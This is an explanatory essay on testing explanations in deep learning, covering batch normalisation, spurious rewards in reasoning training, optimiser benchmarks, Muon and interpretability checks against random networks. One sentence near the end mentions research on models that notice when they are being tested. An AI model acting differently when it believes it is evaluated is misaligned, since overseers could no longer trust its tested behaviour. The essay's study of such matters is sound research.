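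Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested both predictions on an image classifier. The normalised network trained much better than the ordinary one, but its layers' inputs were only slightly steadier. The researchers then added random noise after each normalisation layer, with a mean and spread that changed at every training step. The noise made the inputs less steady than in the ordinary network, but the noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the ordinary one.

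Ioffe and Szegedy claimed that batch normalisation works by keeping the inputs steady, but here it worked without doing so. A defender could reply that the same noise stopped the ordinary network from training at all, so unsteady inputs can do harm, and that each normalisation layer removes much of the shift introduced before it. Santurkar and colleagues also tried a broader definition of the shift. They computed a layer's gradient, updated all the layers before it, and computed the gradient again. If batch normalisation reduced the shift, the two gradients should have been more similar in the normalised network, but they were about as similar or less so. In a 25-layer linear network, the two gradients were nearly identical without normalisation and almost unrelated with it, although the normalised network learned far better.

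They proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss surface smoother. On a smooth surface the gradient changes little over the length of a step, so larger steps are safe. The gradient changed up to about 100 times less along the direction of a step in the normalised network than in the ordinary one, especially early in training. Three other ways of normalising also smoothed the loss and improved training about as much, even though they let the inputs shift more than in an ordinary network.

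This evidence is stronger against the old explanation than for the new one. The noise experiment removed the supposed cause, and the benefit remained. A comparable test of smoothness would keep the normalisation but roughen the loss, and measure whether training slowed. In these measurements smoothness and fast training appeared together, so something else might cause both.

*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests another explanation, that batch normalisation helps by separating the length of a unit's weight vector from its direction, so that training can adjust each on its own. Weight normalisation, a simpler technique built on that separation, speeds up training in a similar way. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes a further explanation for networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer. In this account,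 batch normalisation makes the network rely on its shallower paths at the start of training, which smooths the loss. The edge-of-stability experiments complicate any account based on smoothness, because the learning rate helps determine how sharply curved the loss becomes. Internal covariate shift is hard to defend after the noise experiment, but these studies have not tested its best-known replacement as severely.

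### Rewards that carried no information

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to improve a language model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, often 16, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. The obvious explanation for the improvement is that the model learns which answers are right. If so, a reward that does not depend on the right answer should not help.

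*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with seven billion weights. Before the training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
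| A correct answer, with only one problem to train on | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The standard error of a score on 500 problems is about two points, so the choice of problems can't account for a gain of 21. But the gains depended heavily on the model family. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Meta's Llama 3 models improved little or got worse when the reward was random or wrong.

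The obvious explanation therefore doesn't account for much of the gain in one model family, though correct rewards still did best. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a harder competition held after the model's training data cutoff, where the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The result was a problem for other researchers, because many had tested new rewards mainly on Qwen models, on which almost any reward seemed to work. Shao and colleagues repeated two such published methods on other model families, and the methods often produced no gain.

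### Habits, memory or a low starting score

Shao and colleagues think the training strengthened the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Of these answers, 60.9 per cent were correct, against 28.0 per cent of those written only in words. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6 per cent of its answers contained code.

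They tested this explanation by changing the habit directly. When they made the model begin every answer by proposing to use Python, its score rose by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening cut the score of a Llama model, which did not have the habit, by 21.6 points. They then withheld the reward from any answer that contained code. The gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared, as it should if the explanation is right, but the gain on MATH-500 from rewarding wrong answers did not. Code therefore can't fully explain the gains, and the researchers suggest that the model also learned to repeat itself less.

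Random rewards push each kind of answer up as often as down, so they should not strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues suggested that they do so because of clipping, which stops training from pushing a token's probability more than a set amount, typically 20 per cent, above or below its previous value. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012. Likely tokens, including those that belong to habits, would then have more room to grow. When the researchers removed clipping in three different ways, the usual improvement did not appear within 650 steps, although results without clipping varied a lot between seeds.

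In June 2025, Shao and colleagues called the clipping explanation a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they give clipping as the explanation. Two months earlier, Chen, Li and colleagues had reported the opposite result in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs with the same model and random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and the model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it.

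They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs, because the larger part is random and mostly cancels out over many steps, while a small bias in a constant direction adds up.

Chen and colleagues put forward a new explanation, in which random rewards help models that already get most answers right. Suppose n of a group of 16 answers are correct. True rewards would give the correct answers a total credit above the group average of

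n(16 − n)/16

which is 4 when n = 8 and 1.75 when n = 14. They show that the credit lost through random rewards is, on average, smaller for the stronger model. But the average loss follows exactly the same formula as the credit itself, so random rewards leave correct answers with no credit on average, however strong the model is. The formula helps to explain why the scores of strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they rise. The explanation did make a successful prediction. A strong Llama model, trained on the answers of a more capable model, improved with random rewards, while a smaller Qwen model did not improve in the same way.

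A rival explanation is that the model had already memorised the test answers, and random rewards merely prompt it to retrieve them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released in 2025, after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any of the problems. This is strong evidence that the MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

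Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. They conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical ability, explains the earlier gains from random rewards on competition problems. But the experiment also changed the task to long sums with fractions, and the reward had to give partial credit because exact answers were so rare. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with long sums.

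Later experiments support both sides. Chen and colleagues saw a Llama model improve, but this doesn't settle the matter, because they say the models it came from were also contaminated. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside Qwen models for the mechanism that retrieves stored answers. On the other side, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a partly trained OLMo2 model whose accuracy rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent with random rewards. The training prompts included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, with random tokens in place of the problem. The instruction made a large difference, which suggests that it triggered a useful habit that training then strengthened. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model that doesn't share Qwen's way of reasoning improved on two tasks with spurious rewards, so the habit need not involve code.

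Some of the gain may come from an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's untrained model did much worse when they put the questions into the official chat format, and that much of its apparent improvement came from getting used to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised ones. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) gives the same untrained model a score of 64.3 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 49.4 in *Spurious Rewards*. With the higher starting score, the model trained on coin tosses would have gained 6.5 points instead of 21.4, though a different format might also have changed its final score.

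*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations can also all be true. A model might have memorised some answers, have a useful habit and be unused to the chat format, and random training might help with all three.

### Gains smaller than the noise

The random-reward gain is large, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found that many other reported gains from reinforcement learning were too small to distinguish from luck. A popular test, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. When they ran the same model with 20 different seeds, its score on this test could vary by up to 15 points. Changing the hardware moved one model's score by 8 points.

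They therefore tested published models again with the same software and hardware, using ten seeds on the small tests. Seven of these models came from one small starting model, R1-Distill-1.5B, through further reinforcement learning meant to make it more accurate. The starting model averaged 28.7 per cent on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 between seeds. One descendant, Open-RS2, averaged 31.3 with a standard deviation of 7.7. The standard error of the difference is

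√((4.8² + 7.7²)/10) ≈ 2.9

so the gain of 2.6 points is smaller than its own error. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent. Only one of the seven, DeepScaleR, improved robustly across the tests. Its gain on AIME 2024 was 8.3 points, about three standard errors.

Reinforcement learning did better when it started from models that had only been pretrained. A method called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3 to 79.4 per cent on MATH-500. But the model's score on AIME 2025 rose only from 8.7 to 8.8 per cent, which suggests that the gain was specific to older tests. Training on worked solutions from stronger models improved scores on AIME 2025 as well as on the older tests.

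The same researchers checked two general claims about reasoning models. Longer answers were wrong more often, even when the models had not reached their length limit. The researchers did not find a consistent loss of variety in models' answers after reinforcement learning, which others had reported and explained with theory. Researchers should repeat the measurement of a gain or side effect before explaining it, because the explanation is wasted if the effect does not exist.

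### Faster optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. AdamW, a version of Adam, has long been the standard choice for pretraining language models. Papers that propose a replacement often claim that it trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast and attribute the speedup to the new rule. If the new rule is the cause, the speedup should remain when AdamW is tuned as carefully as the replacement.

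Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives. On smaller models, they adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change helped, and used the results to predict good settings for larger models. They measured speed-up by how much less data an optimiser needs than AdamW to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 11 billion tokens and another optimiser needs 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.1.

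No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. On the largest models tested, with 1.2 billion weights, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Much of the originally reported advantage came from a weak baseline. Several papers had compared their optimisers with AdamW at a learning rate copied from GPT-3's training recipe, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. Giving both optimisers the same settings isn't fair either, because the best weight decay, for example, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and 0.1 for AdamW.

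Sophia's history shows how hard it can be to compare training methods fairly. Its inventors reported that it was twice as fast as AdamW. They had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW unusually low. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models with fewer than half a billion weights. Soap's inventors tuned their baseline separately and claimed a speed-up of 1.4 times, which came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

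Such comparisons also depend on the conditions. In a benchmark by Semenov and others, two variants of AdamW beat Muon, which was among the best optimisers in tests by Wen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Semenov's group tuned most thoroughly with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen's group used batches of at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which favours optimisers that average out the noise. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on an initial investigation. If it is right, optimisers can rank differently at laboratories that use different batch sizes.

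In 2021 Schmidt and others found that unequal tuning could account for most of the speed-ups claimed for optimisers at the time. Yet *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) still introduces Muon as an optimiser shown to double training efficiency. The source it cites used the same settings, such as the learning rate, for Muon and the optimiser it was compared with.

### Why Muon works

Muon's advantage on small models survived equal tuning, so there is something to explain. The weights between two layers form a table, and so does their gradient. Any such table M is a product

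M = U S Vᵀ

where U and V contain perpendicular directions and S contains the strength of each direction. Muon replaces every strength with 1 and steps along U Vᵀ. If the gradient has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, ordinary gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far in the first, while Muon moves them equally far in both. Muon applies this to an average of recent gradients, called the momentum, and uses a quick approximation to U Vᵀ.

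Theorists have offered many reasons why this should help, and *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) lists several. One is that Muon's step reduces the loss fastest among all steps that stretch no input by more than a fixed amount. Another is that equal strengths stop the dominant patterns in the data from drowning out rare but important ones. The paper also proposes that Muon acts like a hidden skip connection, which would still leave us to explain why skip connections work. *AMUSE* (2026) cites further accounts based on the shape of the loss surface and on balanced learning of different components.

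The first of these reasons is a theorem about the formula. It is true whether or not Muon trains quickly, so it can't show that the property it describes causes the fast training. Some of the theory also describes a different optimiser from the one people use. *Insights on Muon from Simple Quadratics* (2026) points out that theorists often assume an exact U Vᵀ, while engineers deliberately use an approximation with non-negligible errors. Many analyses leave out momentum, but *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (2026) shows that Muon does worse in pretraining without it.

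The account based on rare patterns is easier to test, because it predicts that Muon helps most with rare kinds of example. AMUSE cites evidence that Muon improves results for minority groups in unbalanced data. Xie (2026), in *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima*, predicts that engineers should do better by switching from Muon to ordinary gradient descent with momentum late in training. At that stage, most of the gradient is noise from the choice of examples, and Muon amplifies this noise by giving every direction equal strength. This is a mathematical argument about a simplified loss, and a few training runs with and without the switch would test it.

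A good explanation should also account for the pattern that Wen and colleagues found. Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew, and the optimisers Soap and Kron overtook Muon when there was much more training data per weight. Extrapolating from their results, they predict that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with seven billion weights. The prediction may well be wrong, because that model would be almost six times the size of their largest, and the developers of the much larger Kimi K2 chose a variant of Muon. Testing it would help to decide between the explanations if their supporters said beforehand which result they expect.

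### An explanation that predicted how deep a network can be

Very deep networks used to be hard to train, and the standard explanation is that signals vanish or explode on their way through the layers. Suppose each layer multiplies the average squared size of the gradient by a factor χ. After L layers the gradient's squared size has changed by

χ^L

Over 10,000 layers, a factor of 1.01 per layer compounds to about 10^43, and an update destroys what the early layers have learned. A factor of 0.99 compounds to about 10^−44, and the early layers learn nothing.

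In 2018 researchers could already calculate such factors for simple networks from the spread of their random starting weights. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the calculation to convolutional networks, which suit images. Information about the input can also disappear on the way forward. If the starting weights are too small, all inputs come to look alike after many layers, and if they are too large, nearly identical inputs come to look unrelated. When the difference between two inputs shrinks by a factor c in each layer, it fades over a typical depth of

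ξ = −1/ln c

which is about 100 layers for c = 0.99 and 1,000 for c = 0.999. The theory predicts that a network can learn only if its depth is not much greater than ξ. Xiao and colleagues trained networks with 10 to 600 layers and many different starting weights, and the boundary between those that learned and those that did not closely followed the predicted curve.

At a critical spread of the starting weights, c equals 1 and ξ is infinite, so the theory sets no limit on depth. But c is only an average. A layer may still stretch signals in some directions and shrink them in others, and these effects build up over many layers. Starting with orthogonal weights prevents this, because they preserve the length of every signal. In a test with 4,000 layers, a network that started with ordinary random weights at the critical spread was still below 60 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits after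 90,000 training steps, while one that started with orthogonal weights reached 95 per cent after 10,000.

On small photographs, very deep networks with orthogonal weights learned their training examples perfectly but still did worse on new ones as depth increased. According to the theory, most spatial detail fades with depth even when the average signal does not. If so, starting with weights that are spread less widely over neighbouring positions should reduce the damage. Xiao and colleagues compared five degrees of spreading and found that accuracy fell faster with depth when the weights were more spread out, as predicted. They then combined orthogonal weights with no spreading at all and trained networks of 10,000 layers, without batch normalisation or skip connections. These reached 99 per cent on the digits and 82 per cent on the photographs, and needed no more passes through the data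 than networks with 1,250 layers.

The theory explains whether a deep network can learn, but not why depth is useful. Accuracy on new images stopped improving between tens and hundreds of layers, and a 50-layer network that processed the photographs at higher resolution reached 89.9 per cent. Xiao and colleagues infer that batch normalisation and skip connections probably improve networks in ways other than making them trainable. Their experiments used small images and one smooth type of unit. Within those limits, engineers could use the theory to build networks that nobody had managed to train before. Maximal update parameterisation later used the same kind of reasoning about signal size to choose learning rates.

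### What separates the cases

Engineers had no reason to stop using batch normalisation when its explanation failed, because the method still worked. But the explanation could have misled anyone trying to improve on the method, since the obvious next step would have been to make the inputs even steadier. With optimisers, the gain itself shrank, so theorists might have tried to explain an improvement that was partly due to a badly chosen learning rate.

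When an explanation is refuted, researchers also tend to want a replacement, and they may judge it less strictly, even though ruling out one cause gives little evidence about which of the remaining ones is right. Smoothness replaced internal covariate shift because measurements of it correlated with fast training. Chen and colleagues had good evidence against clipping, but the formula they proposed instead doesn't explain a gain.

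The theory of signal propagation did better because it predicted, before the experiment, how deep a network could be and still learn. The experiment could have found networks that learned beyond that depth or failed well short of it. The prime-number theory makes no such numerical prediction. The code habit is an intermediate case because it led to several successful predictions and one failure, which showed that the explanation was incomplete.

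Four chosen cases are not enough to estimate what share of published explanations fail. Researchers usually test an explanation because it is famous or because they doubt it, and a test that overturns a famous idea is easier to publish than one that confirms it. The systematic comparisons measure how often reported performance gains hold up, but only in narrow settings. Only one of seven small reasoning models improved robustly over its starting point. Wen and colleagues' comparison included five optimisers with published speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. The published figure was 2 for four of them, but none reached it in the comparison. To estimate the share of explanations that fail, researchers would have to draw papers at random, write down with the original authors what each explanation predicts for a new network, and then run all of those experiments.

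## Can explanations of a network's inner workings be told from chance?

Researchers can test an explanation of a training method by changing the method and training again. An explanation of what happens inside a trained network is harder to check because nobody knows the right answer. But researchers can apply the tool that produced the explanation to a network with nothing to find, such as one whose weights are still random. If the tool produces an equally convincing explanation there, its output on the trained network is weak evidence.

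Four kinds of tool are common. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that most affect the output. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a review is favourable, from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. In circuit discovery, researchers switch off or swap parts of a network to look for a small set of parts that produces a given behaviour on its own.

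### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signals predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, with all its weights replaced by random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, averaged the activations over each sentence, reduced every layer to its principal components, and tested each component for correlation with the reviewer's opinion. Some components passed the usual test for statistical significance, even though the network had not been trained.

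Suppose a researcher checks 50 components in each of 12 layers, which makes 600 tests. A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no relation, so the expected number of false findings is

600 × 0.05 = 30

and, if the tests are independent, the chance of finding nothing at all is about one in 23 trillion. With 300 sentences, a correlation of only 0.11 is enough to pass. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Each component then needs a result that chance would produce less than once in 12,000 tries, which takes a correlation of about 0.23, and the risk of even one false finding falls to 5 per cent or less.

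This correction would have removed the false positives in the salmon study, but it doesn't solve the problem with probes, because their success on a random network isn't due to luck. A probe on the random BERT also predicted the reviewers' opinions better than guessing. A random network gives the same word the same starting vector every time, and its random layers scramble those vectors without erasing them, so a probe can learn which scrambled patterns go with words like "terrible". The information the probe uses is real, but it comes from the review rather than from any useful processing by the network.

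The researchers therefore compared the trained BERT with 100 random versions, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every trained layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, though the later layers showed a clear upward trend. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.

A third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the way Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents their names. The model's word vectors accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation before any layer had processed them. Passing these trained vectors through random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent by the last layer, while the trained layers kept it slightly higher. The difference in the final layers was about 25 times the typical spread between random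 networks, so training the layers had clearly contributed. But a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with geographic information that was already in the word vectors.

Similarly, Adebayo and others showed in 2018 that some saliency maps still looked plausible after they randomised the network's weights. A map that outlines the dog in a photograph may reflect the edges in the picture rather than anything the network has learned.

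### Sparse autoencoders with nothing to find

Sparse autoencoders can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers have a language model describe each feature and then score the description. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores can be used to tell a trained network from a random one. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised copies of them. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features from examples of text that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether the marked words in new examples were the ones that activated the feature.

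In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and its random copies overlapped. The gap was wider in the smaller models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, which removed even the word's identity. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, one on a single-layer language model and one on chess, in which trained networks clearly did better.

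A feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and exists in a random network as well as a trained one. To look for more abstract features, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens, which is higher when the activation is spread more widely. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones, so the autoencoders had found something different in the trained networks that the usual scores did not reflect. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, though, because the meaningless control had high entropy throughout.

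In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They also built artificial data in which each data point was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, and 99.9 per cent when all the directions were equally common. An autoencoder can therefore find the right directions, but accurate reconstruction doesn't show that it has.

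On a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, one baseline fixed the dictionary directions at random, and another did the same with the weights that determine when to use each direction. A third let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from a random start. It scored 0.88 for how well a language model could describe its features, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. The two also scored about the same, 0.73 and 0.72, on a causal test in which researchers replace some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

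That result is less damaging than it looks, because turning 37 degrees can bring a random direction much closer to a given feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between the two is typically about 0.02 before the turn and can reach 0.6 after it. The stricter baselines are better evidence about chance, and they scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on the causal test. Learning the directions therefore did improve the edits, but without those baselines a score of 0.6 would have looked respectable. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

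### More than 45,000 explanations of six units

Even when a network has learned something, the evidence may fit many accounts of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose a network so small that they could try almost every explanation. It had two inputs and six hidden units, and it computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The two methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

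The researchers first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and testing whether the remainder still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85. They then assigned a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to each unit in a circuit and kept every assignment consistent with the unit's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such assignments on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that might carry out their steps. To test a match, they inserted a unit's activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test, in 159 different arrangements.

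These counts include near-duplicates, since two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. XOR is also an unusually weak test of an explanation, because it has only four combinations of inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. But as the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Nobody can run such a search on a large language model, so it isn't known how far the problem extends to these models.

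Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why explanations of networks are often not identifiable. The first is underspecification, where several descriptions fit the same data. Each BERT activation vector has 768 numbers, so by Cover's formula a probe can normally fit the labels of 300 sentences perfectly, in infinitely many ways, even if a coin toss decided the labels. Researchers can reduce this problem by allowing only simpler probes and scoring them on new sentences.

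The second is overdetermination, in which several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose units A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, since the two are equally simple. But if a researcher sets X to 0 and forces A to 1, the real network outputs 1, while the circuit containing only B outputs 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves only the explanation that includes both units.

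This is a good argument for interventions, provided that researchers choose ones that distinguish between the rival explanations. The right choice is clear in this example, but in a large network nobody knows beforehand where the spare pathways are, and some may operate only in certain contexts.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether uniqueness matters, since an explanation might be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Either one-unit circuit is good enough for prediction as long as nobody interferes with the network, but neither is good enough for control. If an engineer disabled A to stop the behaviour, B would still produce it, and if the behaviour were rare, the engineer might not notice for a long time.

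### How to run the comparison

A random network is one kind of null model, meaning a comparison system known to lack the thing claimed. To use it, a researcher applies the whole procedure to the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences. The researcher then randomises the network, repeats every step, including any tuning, and does this B times. If k of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

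p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

is the probability to report. Suppose a probe is right 80 per cent of the time on the trained network and 74 per cent on average on 100 random ones, three of which reach 80. Then p = 4/101, or about 0.04. The trained network's advantage is six points, not the 30 that a comparison with coin-tossing would suggest.

Twenty random networks are enough for a single test at the 0.05 level, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048. A researcher who tests 12 layers and corrects for the multiple tests needs a p of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. None of these networks needs training, and some null models require only a change to stored activations, which limits the computation needed even for a large model.

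Different null models answer different questions.

| What the researcher randomises | What a higher score without the randomisation suggests |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Training contributed something |
| All the weights except the word vectors | The layers added something to the word vectors |
| The labels | The probe found a real relation |
| The axes, by rotating the activations | The result depends on individual units |

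A poorly chosen null model makes the test useless. Rotating the activations, for example, normally leaves the accuracy of a linear probe unchanged, because the probe can rotate its boundary to match. The scale of the random weights matters too. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones produced a network more like the trained one than the model's original starting weights did. As with preregistration, it is best to choose the null model before seeing which one gives the most flattering result.

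If the trained network scores higher than the baseline, training has affected the score, but the researcher's explanation of the difference may still be wrong. If it doesn't score higher, the property may still be present in the activations, as parts of speech are in most of BERT's layers, but the researcher can't conclude that the network computed it.

### Watching a mechanism form

Another safeguard is to look at how a supposed mechanism develops during training. Naomi Saphra argues for this in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), comparing researchers who study only finished networks to naturalists before Darwin. Europeans once believed that small birds fed cuckoo chicks out of Christian hospitality. This explanation fitted what people saw and became untenable only when they considered how the cuckoo's habits had evolved. A structure in a trained network might likewise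 be a side effect with no function, or a remnant of an early stage of training, as the human tailbone is a remnant of a tail.

Saphra gives an example from her own research. Her group had trained text classifiers with different random seeds and found that they fell into clusters that handled new examples differently. The group suspected that training runs had become trapped in separate regions of the loss surface. But one cluster might have contained slower runs that would later join the other, and the group couldn't tell which explanation was right from the finished networks alone. The researchers then examined earlier checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and found that networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it over time. Some others moved to the better cluster, so the first explanation was mostly right but needed qualifying.

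This check takes little effort when checkpoints exist, and the makers of Pythia have published theirs. It can expose an explanation that has the order of events wrong, such as when a network already performs a task before the supposed mechanism appears. It is less able to rule out something that just happens to grow along with performance. Jeffares and van der Schaar's count of prime-numbered weights tracked a network's progress throughout training but was meaningless. Saphra accepts that causal claims also need interventions.

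### Explanations that are useful but inexact

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists can learn from explanations that only approximate what a network does, just as they learn from other simplified models, as long as they state the limits of the simplification and test what it suggests.

Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Explanation tools suggested that the best network relied on nerve structures and two less-studied types of hormone cell, rather than on the cells that make insulin. The tools also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue directly and found that the clusters of hormone cells lay significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass.

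This is a persuasive case for using such tools to get ideas. The distance between two kinds of cell is a fact about the pancreas and would hold even if the tools had misdescribed the network, so the finding can't show that the tools described the network correctly. Oh acknowledges relying on one case study and leaves open how to measure whether an explanation has stayed within its limits.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly accurate network with a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't reveal how the world works. For example, a network might forecast storms accurately from a barometer, and an explanation might correctly show that it relies on the barometer, but barometers don't cause storms. Accuracy concerns whether the network's outputs match events, and faithfulness concerns whether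 the explanation matches the network, but neither tests whether the network's workings match the causes of the weather. An explanation can therefore suggest how something might work, but scientists need outside evidence, such as an experiment on the thing itself, to show that it does work that way.

Oh's defence, like Sullivan's case for learning from opaque networks, concerns understanding the world. It helps much less in AI safety, where researchers need to understand the network itself and have to test an approximate explanation on that network.

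### Full explanation or practical use

By the end of 2026, two of the best-known interpretability teams had moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues. The team now validates its research on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. It starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designs new ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cites work at Anthropic on models that notice when they are being tested, in which adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex techniques. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda praised probes as a "really boring technique" that works. Wiblin, the interviewer, reports that Nanda considers the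 field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

Nanda recommends probes even though they gave misleading results on random networks. These positions are compatible because a probe that reliably catches bad behaviour is useful even if it reveals no mechanism. The ambitious programme is harder. Even if people could in principle understand everything important in a network, as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds, researchers would still need evidence that singles out the right explanation.

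*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that scores will crowd out understanding. Interpretability takes extra effort but must beat methods that never look inside the network, so the post argues that only research that raises the score will survive. This is a real risk, but researchers who aim for understanding also need a way to notice when they only feel that they understand, and a comparison with a random network is roughly the minimum check.

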